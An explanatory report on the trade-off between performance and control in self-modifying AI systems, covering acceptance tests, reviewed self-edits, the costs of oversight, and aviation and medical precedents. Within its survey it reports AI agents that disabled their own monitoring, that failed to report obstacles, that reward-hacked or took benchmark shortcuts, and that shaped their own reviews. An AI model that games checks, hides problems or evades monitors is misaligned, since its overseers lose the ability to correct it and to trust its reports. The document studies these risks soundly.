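### A budget for mistakes

The two-gate rule demands large gains partly because one set of cases has to serve for every edit. The Statistical Gödel Machine, from Wu and colleagues, instead draws fresh evidence for each candidate, so it needs no limit on capacity. It keeps the probability of ever accepting an edit that brings no improvement below a chosen level $\delta$. The $k$-th attempt may, for example, use a share of

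$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

and these shares add up to $\delta$ however long the system runs. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. The system starts with 1 unit and, on each new case, bets half of its total that the candidate will beat the current version. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the total ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the total must reach 20 for the candidate to pass, which takes eight straight wins. With $\delta=0.05$, the total must reach 2,200 on the tenth attempt, which takes nineteen straight wins.

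A simpler version uses a fixed number of cases, $n$, and requires a measured gain of more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)/n}$. With 1,000 fresh cases per attempt and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is 9 points on the first attempt, 12 on the tenth and 16 on the hundredth. All three are below the 23 points that the two-gate rule requires, but by the hundredth attempt the system has used 100,000 cases.

In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a system spent 40 rounds adjusting a program for numerical integration, and the researchers repeated the run 2,000 times. When the system accepted any edit that won a comparison on eight cases, 76.5% of the runs included at least one edit that brought no improvement. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, no run included such an edit, and the final program solved slightly more problems (77.7% against 75.8%), but the runs took 8.9 times as many comparisons. An ordinary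 test at the 5% level for each edit, with no overall error budget, did equally well and used slightly fewer comparisons.

In four other simulated settings, the overall budget reduced the share of runs with such an edit from 3–4% to at most 0.2%, but final performance was lower in all four. Nearly all the mistaken edits it prevented would have had no effect, so it avoided little harm, and it also rejected useful edits. In a separate calculation with at most 512 comparisons, an edit with a real gain of 10 points had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level and a 4.6% chance on the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test would have raised that to 14.6%.

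In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) relax the requirement with a method called TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted edits that lose more than a set tolerance, instead of the chance that any bad edit is accepted. One mistake among ten accepted edits then counts for a tenth, so each success allows later tests to be less strict. They compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models, 200 validation cases and 30 rounds per run. The figures below are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model, with gains measured on separate test cases.

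| Acceptance rule | Accepted edits that brought no improvement | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | None accepted | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% (three accepted) | 2.8 |
| PACE, which tests each edit separately | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three of about 1,800 proposals across its two versions, which is unsurprising with so little data. If a total risk of 5% is spread evenly over 30 rounds, a Hoeffding test on 200 cases accepts an edit only if it improves the score by at least about 25 points.

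Keeping any higher score worked better than one would expect from its 45.6%. It ended only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average and beat it in two of the six combinations, so most of its bad edits must have done little harm, or later edits made up for them. Its progress was less steady, though. Its largest fall averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

TRUST also did much better than its guarantee requires. At the experiment's settings, the theorem allows up to 30% of accepted edits, on average, to lose 10 points or more. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much reusing validation cases can distort the test's results, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right limit from data. Like the two-gate rule, both methods need an evaluator that the system cannot rewrite.

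### Whether corrections still work

Capacity may also affect controllability. Suppose the office manager corrects the filter's handling of 20 invoices from new suppliers. A filter with little capacity may have to change how it treats invoices in general to satisfy all 20 corrections. A filter with a capacity far above 20 can memorise those senders and still mishandle invoices from the next new supplier.

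Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) base an argument about safety on this idea in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call a self-modifying system teachable if, after any edits it is allowed to make, people's corrections still change its behaviour in ways that extend to new cases. A system could pass every test of its present behaviour and still lose this property. Edits might remove a concept that a correction depends on, such as consent, or give corrections less weight than task rewards. The system might also start to reject any edit that would make it easier to correct.

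A cap on capacity does not prevent these losses, some of which come from too little flexibility. In an example from the earlier paper, the class of threshold rules has a capacity of only 1, but a machine with a fixed number of memory states cannot learn it because it has no room to store an arbitrarily large threshold. Wang and colleagues therefore want a lower limit as well. After an edit, engineers would apply a fixed batch of corrections, measure the effect on cases outside the batch, and reject the edit if the effect was too small. Wang and colleagues also suggest reserving some adjustable weights for corrections alone.

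The evidence is thin, and the paper presents it as a toy illustration. The experiment trained the same small classifier for a shorter and a longer time, reaching accuracies of 0.917 and 0.915. An identical set of corrections then raised accuracy on held-out correction cases by 0.0050 after the shorter training and 0.0044 after the longer. That difference is much smaller than the variation reported for either figure (0.0039 and 0.0033). Both runs also used the same class of models, so the experiment could not show whether corrections become less effective as capacity grows.

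They also describe the loss of teachability as irreversible. This seems too strong if people can still restore an earlier version. But someone has to notice the loss first, and an ordinary benchmark score might not reveal it. That is a good reason to test directly how a system responds to correction, whatever role capacity turns out to play.

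## What predictability and control cost in performance

Testing whether a system still responds to correction takes time, and the test will sometimes reject an edit that would have raised the score. Other safeguards have similar drawbacks. Whether a safeguard makes the result worse depends on whether designers judge the result by the score or by the intended goal.

### The trade-off in symbols

Let $S$ be the set of versions that a system could reach, and let $C$ be the ones among them that pass a control requirement, such as "people can undo anything this version does". Write $M(v)$ for the score of version $v$ and $G(v)$ for how well it serves the intended goal. Every version in $C$ is also in $S$, so

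$$\max_{v\in C} M(v)\;\le\;\max_{v\in S} M(v).$$

The requirement can never raise the best reachable score. It leaves that score unchanged only if a top-scoring version passes.

Requiring predictability and control can raise or lower success at the intended goal, because the system picks its version by score. Let $v_S$ be the highest-scoring version overall, and let $v_C$ be the highest-scoring version that meets the requirement. The score of $v_S$ is at least as high as that of $v_C$, but either version could serve the goal better.

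Suppose the office mail filter has four candidate versions. Each version's score is 100 minus the number of complaints in four weeks. The manager requires that people can undo whatever the filter does and correct it one rule at a time.

| Version | Score | Messages handled correctly | Passes the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five basic rules | 80 | 85% | Yes |
| Twenty readable rules | 88 | 91% | Yes |
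| Trained classifier | 90 | 95% | No |
| Delete all mail from unknown senders | 92 | 70% | No |

The requirement makes the filter adopt the twenty rules instead of deleting mail from unknown senders, which lowers the score by 4 points but raises correct handling by 21. If nobody had proposed the deleting version, the same requirement would have replaced the classifier with the twenty rules, lowering both the score and correct handling.

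The change in the goal has three parts:

$$G(v_C)-G(v_S)=L_S-P-L_C.$$

Choosing by score in the unrestricted search loses $L_S=\max_S G-G(v_S)$, here 95 − 70 = 25 points. Control loses $P=\max_S G-\max_C G$, the gap between the best version overall and the best one that passes, here 95 − 91 = 4 points. Choosing by score among the versions that pass loses $L_C=\max_C G-G(v_C)$, which is zero here. Control therefore raises the chosen version's $G$ by 25 − 4 − 0 = 21 points, from 70 to 91.

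If the score ranked versions exactly as the goal does, $L_S$ and $L_C$ would both be zero, and the requirement could not improve performance but might reduce it. A requirement has more room to help when the metric is bad, but it has to exclude the versions that exploit the metric. Requiring only that rules be readable would not do this, because "delete everything from unknown senders" is readable and still exploits the metric.

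The inequality also concerns the best version a system could reach, and a real search may run out of time before finding it. A requirement that stops the system from building on bad edits can therefore help it find a better version than it would have found without the requirement, as the sealed check did in the Atari study.

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance an AI system loses when it is made to behave as people intend. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that training GPT-3 to follow instructions made it worse at several standard language tests, and that mixing in some of the original training text recovered much of the loss. Researchers at Anthropic reported the same year that training models to be helpful and harmless lowered the scores of small models, while larger ones did as well as before or better. Neither study involved a system that modifies itself, and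 the available figures for such systems mostly concern particular safeguards.

### Edits that reviewers reject

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite its whole harness, including the core code, if each change passes a review. After automatic checks, the software takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed change. A panel of language models then reviews the change, and the software checks the fingerprint again so that the agent cannot swap the code after approval. A separate supervisor program controls the stop command, and the agent cannot raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools.

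One copy of the agent, called Hope, has talked with the public and edited itself since February 2026. By 6 August it had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and its code history contained 1,085 self-modifications. Reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts. At that rate the agent needs 1/(1 − 0.635), or about 2.7, attempts for every edit it keeps, and nearly two thirds of the drafting and reviewing effort goes into edits that never take effect. However, 1,085 out of 1,522 would mean that reviewers blocked only 29% overall, so perhaps they have become stricter, or the two totals cover different things.

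The block rate also doesn't measure how many good edits the review prevented, because some of the blocked edits would have done harm and the agent may have fixed and resubmitted others. To measure the loss, someone would have to run blocked edits and see what they did.

The benchmark scores are somewhat reassuring. Ouroboros solved 86.97% of its trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 86.74% after an audit found that it had taken a shortcut in one of them, while the best rival scored 83.8%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well agents operate a desktop computer, Ouroboros scored 90.69% and the best rival 90.19%. Both of Ouroboros's results were the highest anyone had reported.

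The benchmark scores are weak evidence of how review affects performance, because Razzhigaev and colleagues tested frozen copies with self-modification switched off and had no unreviewed version for comparison. On Terminal-Bench, Ouroboros used Claude Opus 5 while the closest rival used Claude Fable 5, so the model may account for some of the difference. Each score also has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 2.9-point lead could well be due to chance. When Ouroboros and a rival harness ran on the same model, they were nearly level on two benchmarks (58.2% against 59.4%, and 78.2% against 78.8%). Ouroboros was ahead on a third, which tests learning over a series of tasks. With review, Ouroboros is therefore not visibly behind hand-built agents, but it might have improved more without review.

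The review also has weak points. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots, and the wider check of the whole codebase runs only if the owner selects it. At one point Hope's self-reviews kept failing because the code didn't fit in the model's context. Hope fixed this by writing a routine that ranks files by how many others depend on them and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The fix was sensible, but it means that code the agent wrote now helps determine what its self-reviews cover.

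### Limits on what the system may change

A system can also lose performance because some useful edits are off limits. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *BOXBOX*. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna four hours to make a real software project run faster. The agent can ask a separate program, the kernel, to pause the work at any time. The agent then studies the record of the task so far and rewrites its harness. The kernel checks the new harness and resumes the task with it, or with the old one if the new one fails.

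Over 50 projects, this brought the software to 1.70 times its original speed. An agent with a fixed harness reached 1.44 times, and one with a harness optimised beforehand on other projects reached only 1.28 times. The researchers then restricted the system in two ways on 14 of the projects.

| Version of BOXBOX | Speed-up after four hours | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| May edit the whole harness, at any time | 1.584 | $15.07 |
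| May edit only certain parts | 1.349 | $16.07 |
| Reviews its harness every 30 minutes | 1.508 | $21.58 |

Limiting the edits reduced the gain over the original speed from 58% to 35%. A fixed timetable, which would let people know when the agent will change, reduced the gain by less but cost 43% more money. With only 14 projects, the timetable's smaller effect on speed may not be real. Tan and colleagues limited the edits to follow the design of an earlier system, rather than for safety. A limit designed around the parts that matter most for control might reduce the gain much less.

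Even in the unrestricted version, the code that judged correctness and its hidden test cases stayed outside the agent's workspace, and the kernel still controlled switching between harnesses. That control probably made the agent's freedom workable. An agent that breaks its own harness mid-task may be unable to repair it, but the kernel can restore the old one.

The agent's reviews of its harness accounted for a median of 2.1% of its time and 13.8% of its model cost. These figures measure the overhead of self-modification, not of oversight, because no person or independent model was checking anything.

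Tan and colleagues warn that BOXBOX is a research prototype and not ready for production. They want human oversight of each harness change before it takes effect. The typical run had five reviews. If a person took 24 minutes to approve each one while the agent waited, approvals would use two of the four hours. BOXBOX had reached a speed-up of 1.53 after two hours, so it might still beat the unchanging harness. At 45 minutes per approval, only 15 minutes would be left for the work.

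### A fixed task with a free implementation

*Sol-H3* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that speeds up a large video-generating model by editing that model's software, not its own. The system may change how the software combines calculations, arranges data in memory and sends data between chips, but not what the software has to produce. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that without this limit, an agent may redefine its task without anyone intending it, for example by skipping some of the steps that generate a video, and the result then looks like a speed-up.

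Keeping the loop predictable and controlled prevents it from making some of the largest gains. The finished pipeline is up to about 30 times faster than the original, but people designed the change that probably matters most. They replaced 49 steps at full resolution with four at half the width and height and three at full resolution, which by pixel count is the work of four full-resolution steps. The new pipeline produces somewhat different videos, and people decided that the difference was acceptable.

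Requiring exactly the same output can slow a system down even within a fixed task. One way of decoding the video took 0.60 seconds. Compiling the decoder, which means translating it in advance into faster machine instructions, cut this to 0.36 seconds but changed the output very slightly. A rule that allowed no change to the output would have made this step take 68% longer. Other edits did not reduce predictability. For instance, some new routines for rearranging data did less copying and gave results bit-for-bit identical to the old ones.

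These figures may be the closest available estimate of how much speed is lost by keeping a design readable. Researchers seem to rarely compare a program that people can follow with a faster one that they can't, although the comparison would be easy to set up. An experimenter could run the same loop with and without a limit on code length or complexity and measure the difference in speed.

Fixing a task protects only the qualities its description includes. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the variant that scored highest for visual quality had badly damaged dialogue. The researchers now calculate attention exactly for text and audio, and use a faster approximation only for video.

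### When writing is faster than checking

Human review slows a team only modestly as long as it takes less time than writing the change. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, so review takes a fifth of the total time. If an AI system then writes the same change in half an hour, review takes two thirds of the total, and the team is only 3.3 times as fast even though the writing is 8 times as fast. Even if writing took no time at all, the team could never be more than 5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. As a company's AI systems improve, it could get more and more done in the hour it spends on each review, so it is increasingly tempted to shorten the review.

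Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company in roughly this position. In May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as they would without AI, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

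An automated reviewer now reads each proposed change. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But if the amount of code grows eightfold, the rate of serious bugs stays the same, and automated review removes a third of them, people will have more than five times as many left to find as before.

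Faster coding does not necessarily mean faster progress in AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined progress directly and concluded, after 11 weeks of work, that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

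Much of the acceleration is also hidden from people outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. That argument is hard to sustain once the company's unreleased models are included.

Doubling the pace of AI progress probably takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers would have to work around 10 times as fast. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Improving software needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with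 the square root of researchers' speed, so they must work about 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to around 10 because new ideas also get harder to find. The model is very simple, and Cotra says the true figure could be well above or below this.

People who check the work from outside don't automatically get the same help. If the pace of progress really has doubled, METR's 11 weeks covered as much progress as 22 weeks would have before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI),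 a government research body, warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing the most advanced systems.

### Whether stronger models are harder to supervise

Review also takes more work if each model is harder to check than the last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

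OpenAI (November 2026) found in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, the newer model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

These findings are compatible because how often a model misbehaves is separate from how often people notice. Suppose a model takes 10 improper actions in 1,000 tasks and people miss 20% of them, so two go undetected. A stronger model takes only 5, but people miss 60%, so three go undetected. The stronger model behaves better, but the people in charge have less control over the outcome. If they also give it 8 times as many tasks, 24 improper actions go undetected. Unreported obstacles also reduce control, because a manager who believes that the agent read every file has no reason to look for the one it couldn't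 find.

Supervision does not necessarily get harder with every version. In one lineage of research agents, for example, reward hacking became less common. But few studies measure both misbehaviour and the chance of detecting it in the same models, and without both it is impossible to tell whether control is getting better or worse.

### Three views of the trade-off

People who disagree about the trade-off are often talking about different terms of the equation. Some hold that $P$, the performance lost to control itself, cannot be eliminated. Others think that $L_S$, the loss from a bad metric, accounts for most of the apparent conflict. A third group expects $P$ to shrink as systems become more capable.

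Roman Yampolskiy, one of the researchers behind Ouroboros, has long argued that people cannot fully predict or control an AI system more capable than themselves. The Ouroboros paper makes a narrower claim but still describes the conflict between performance and control as inherent. It warns that the process that makes an agent better at its tasks can also give it more autonomy and stronger tools, or weaken the controls on what it does later. The best argument for this view is that a single edit can do both. If an agent switches to a more powerful language model, its score may rise, but what it refuses to do may also change. A gate can avoid that risk only by blocking the edit, which also gives up the gain. The Vingean principle, that nobody can predict every move of a smarter agent, also supports this view.

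BOXBOX supplies some support, since limiting its edits removed two fifths of the gain. But a price that never disappears may still be small. Control also needs less than prediction does. People can stop an agent without knowing what it would have done next, and Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which Hope resisted being shut down. (That is only one agent over 161 days, and it says little about more capable ones.)

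Li and colleagues are closer to the view that poor metrics are to blame. On this view, much of the performance that control seems to take away was never real. An agent that skips steps has not made the video software faster, so forbidding it to skip steps loses no real speed. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar but broader argument in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He writes that self-improvement is only as good as the signal that stands in for human judgement, and that recent gains are concentrated in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. His main example is a study in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents could do the engineering but often failed to recognise that an approach had reached a dead end.

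A better metric would have stopped the mail filter from deleting mail, but the unreadable classifier would still beat the twenty rules by 4 points, so this view explains at most part of the conflict. Even a faithful metric has sampling error, and a firm guarantee against that error can require an implausibly large gain from each edit.

Anthropic's figures are the best evidence that capability and reliability grow together. Over the past year, its staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less, including on the hardest tasks. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. The underlying argument is that a system that misunderstands its instructions is both less useful and harder to control, so better understanding helps with both. Results from 2022 on alignment taxes in larger models are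 consistent with this.

The figures have two weaknesses. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and staff may correct a model less because they check its work less. Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions suggests that checking less would be unwise. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time when a researcher had gone off course, but the models did better only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

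The larger difficulty is that an agent can do nearly everything its users ask and still resist the rare correction that matters, so reliability on everyday tasks does not establish controllability. Anthropic does not claim that it does, and warns that the occasional misalignment of today's models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

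## How aviation, medicine and AI rules limit self-adjusting systems

Long before coding agents existed, aviation engineers found that a self-adjusting system could be reliable in everyday use without being fully under control. In the 1960s, an experimental aircraft made dozens of flights with a controller that adjusted itself to keep performance high. Pilots generally rated it as highly as conventional controllers or higher, but it contributed to the destruction of the aircraft on its last flight.

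### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968, reaching 6.7 times the speed of sound and altitudes above 350,000 feet. At the top of a high flight, the tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, but a few minutes later, in thicker air, a small movement of the tail had a large effect.

A controller's gain sets how far it moves a control surface in response to an error. If the gain is 0.5 and the nose is rising 4 degrees per second too fast, the controller moves the tail by 2 degrees. A low gain makes the aircraft sluggish. If the gain is too high, the controller overcorrects in one direction and then in the other, and the aircraft oscillates. This begins at the critical gain, which depends on the aircraft's speed and the density of the air.

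One of the three X-15s had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that kept raising its own gains until it detected the first signs of oscillation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write its rule as

$$y = |\text{filtered output}| - k_{\text{set}}.$$

The filter passes only the controller's output near the frequency where instability would appear, and $k_{\text{set}}$ is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when $y$ is positive and rises when it is negative. The MH-96 therefore continually adjusted its gain to get the most performance it could without becoming unstable.

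The X-15's adaptive flight control system worked well for most of its 65 flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that it damped oscillations earlier than fixed gains did as the aircraft re-entered the atmosphere. Its designers also did not need accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics. When engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material, the pilots noticed no difference in handling.

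However, the rule measured stability by a single signal, which could fail. A large command could push the electronics to their limits and hide the oscillation the filter was meant to detect. The gain changer then raised the gain past the critical value instead of lowering it. Slack in the mechanical linkages could also delay the drop in gain as the air thickened. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so if pitch control used all their movement, the pilot had no roll control. This had happened briefly on two other flights before the last one, when it happened again.

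### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe in the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested the probe under flight conditions, because the rules didn't require it for equipment that wasn't "flight critical". The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers.

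The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight. Adams's attitude display had two modes, and he seems to have mistaken one for the other. Ground controllers had several signs of trouble, but they told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

Adams recovered from the spin after three turns, but the aircraft was now diving upside down. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

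Barshi and colleagues blame the arcing, not the controller, for starting this chain of events, and they think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission early. But they attribute the aircraft's destruction to the forces from the MH-96's oscillation. The safeguard relied on Adams to switch the controller off when he took manual control, but he was under an extremely heavy workload and apparently forgot.

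The pilot's role is less clear. The original investigation listed vertigo as a contributing factor, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

Dydek and colleagues tested whether a better controller could have handled the electrical fault. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had. They concluded that the fault had changed the aircraft's behaviour too much for the MH-96's adjustments to compensate for, and that the design's weakness was the lack of a mathematical proof of stability. A modern adaptive controller with such a proof completed the same flight in simulation,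 with performance close to normal.

The researchers also claim that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, which a simulation can't establish. They assumed the 80% loss, and in their model it lasts for the rest of the flight, whereas the real disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulation also didn't reproduce his recovery from the spin, so it is weak evidence about the last 24 seconds, when the MH-96 did the most damage. In addition, the new controller had been designed for exactly the kind of failure they simulated.

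### Stable on paper, unstable in practice

A proof of stability applies to a model of the machine. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several families of adaptive controllers were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these proofs unrealistically required the designer to know exactly how the machine's response fell off at high frequencies. Real machines bend, vibrate and respond with small delays, and no practical model includes all of this.

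The failure comes from the way the controller learns. It changes a setting $k$ at a rate given by the error $e$ multiplied by a measured signal $w$. Suppose a small disturbance makes both oscillate at the same frequency, so that $w=b+c\sin\omega t$ and $e=a\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$. Most of the product averages out to zero over time, but one part does not, and $k$ drifts as

$$k(t)\approx k(0)+\tfrac12\,ac\cos(\varphi)\,t.$$

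If both oscillations have an amplitude of 0.1 and are in step, the setting moves by 0.005 per second. This drift is hardly noticeable at first, but it reaches 5 after 17 minutes. Any fast dynamics missing from the model will usually make the system unstable once the setting has moved far enough.

One of their simulations used a constant command and a small, steady oscillation as the disturbance. The output appeared to settle, but one of the settings kept drifting until the system became unstable. Reducing the disturbance only delayed the instability, which takes four times as long to appear when the disturbance is halved. With a constant command, none of the controllers they analysed could stop the drift, whatever the frequency of the disturbance.

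The controller would have looked fine to someone watching only the error. The customer-service agent whose behaviour was stable for 60 rounds and then suddenly got worse may be a loose parallel, although its memory is very different from a single drifting number.

Rohrs and colleagues advised engineers to use these controllers only with a safeguard, such as a stable backup controller. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström suggested switching off adaptation when the incoming data contains too little information to learn from. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, later solved the problem for linear systems in which engineers can measure the full state, using an algorithm that keeps the adjustable settings within a fixed boundary. The original result therefore shows that a proof can fail because of something nobody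 thought to include in the model, but it is not an argument against adaptive control in general.

### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex design, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A decision module automatically switches to a simple, verified backup controller when the machine gets too close to danger.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to show how a verified program can back up an unverified one. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program fails the check or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct and usually fast.

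Aircraft control commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a given command is right. Simplex checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the 747, which airlines had used for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle.

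The switch has to happen well before the danger. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's original 2001 paper, compares this to a car that brakes just before it hits a wall. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ metres to stop. If the decision module checks only every half second, the car may travel another 10 metres before braking, so the switch to braking must be set at 50 metres from the wall.

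For an aircraft, engineers can often describe the recoverable region as

$$x^{\mathsf T}Px\le 1,$$

where $x$ lists how far quantities such as angle and speed are from their targets. They choose the matrix $P$ so that the left-hand side always falls while the simple controller is in charge. Once inside this region, the aircraft stays inside and returns to its targets.

The safeguard reduces performance more when the proven region is smaller. If engineers can guarantee only half the braking force, the car must start to brake 90 metres from the wall, even if the brakes are much better than that. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce this loss for mobile robots by calculating the region for the current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers.

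Sha relies on simplicity more than on having several advanced controllers vote, for reasons he illustrates with a simple model. In the model, a program's reliability is $e^{-C/E}$, where $C$ is its complexity and $E$ is the effort spent on it. With illustrative values of $C=1$ and $E=10$, one program has a reliability of about 90%. If three teams share the same effort, each program has a reliability of 74%, and a majority vote is right only 83% of the time, even if their faults are independent. A backup with a tenth of the single program's complexity and half its effort has a reliability of 98%.

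Simplex also requires that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the decision module. The X-15 lacked this protection, so a failing MH-96 could interfere with the pilot's own control. For a self-modifying agent, the requirement means keeping the supervisor and the saved earlier version where the agent cannot modify them.

Researchers now apply the design to AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for systems that are too complex to verify fully. *GURU* (2026) extends it to a hierarchy of learned agents, in which a rules engine determines when validated software must take over.

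### Approving changes before they happen

Simplex limits what a system does while it is running, while medical regulators have looked for ways to approve a system's future changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the maker can sell the new version. This process is slow for software that improves with new data. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes together with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

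The guidance asks the maker for three documents.

1. A description of modifications lists each planned change in enough detail to test it. It also states whether the change will be automatic and whether every device will get the same one.
2. A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
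3. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do in combination.

The last document addresses a weakness of the self-healing agent described earlier. The agent's rules each passed when tested alone, but they seemed to do worse as more were added.

Suppose a program detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its maker plans to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The protocol might require 95% confidence that the program finds more than 85% of cases. If the retrained version finds 90% of 100 test cases, the margin of error is about 6 points and the lower limit is 84%, so it fails. If it finds 90% of 300 cases, the lower limit is nearly 87%, so it passes and the maker can release the update without another review.

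The plan doesn't cover a change that is missing from the list or fails its tests. It also can't be used to give the device a new purpose, such as finding lung cancer. The ordinary rules apply to these changes, and usually require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the plan itself generally needs a new review, so the maker can't loosen its own acceptance rule.

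American law also guards against gradual decline. Many new medical devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before the planned changes, which keeps the original standard in place.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar but less detailed rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A substantial modification to such a system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. If the system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later learning.

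The FDA and the EU's AI Act differ most in who checks planned changes. The FDA reviews the change plan. Under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems do their own assessments, so a system might go on sale without anyone outside the company having examined its planned changes. AI in medical devices is usually an exception, because European device law already requires an independent body to assess most of it.

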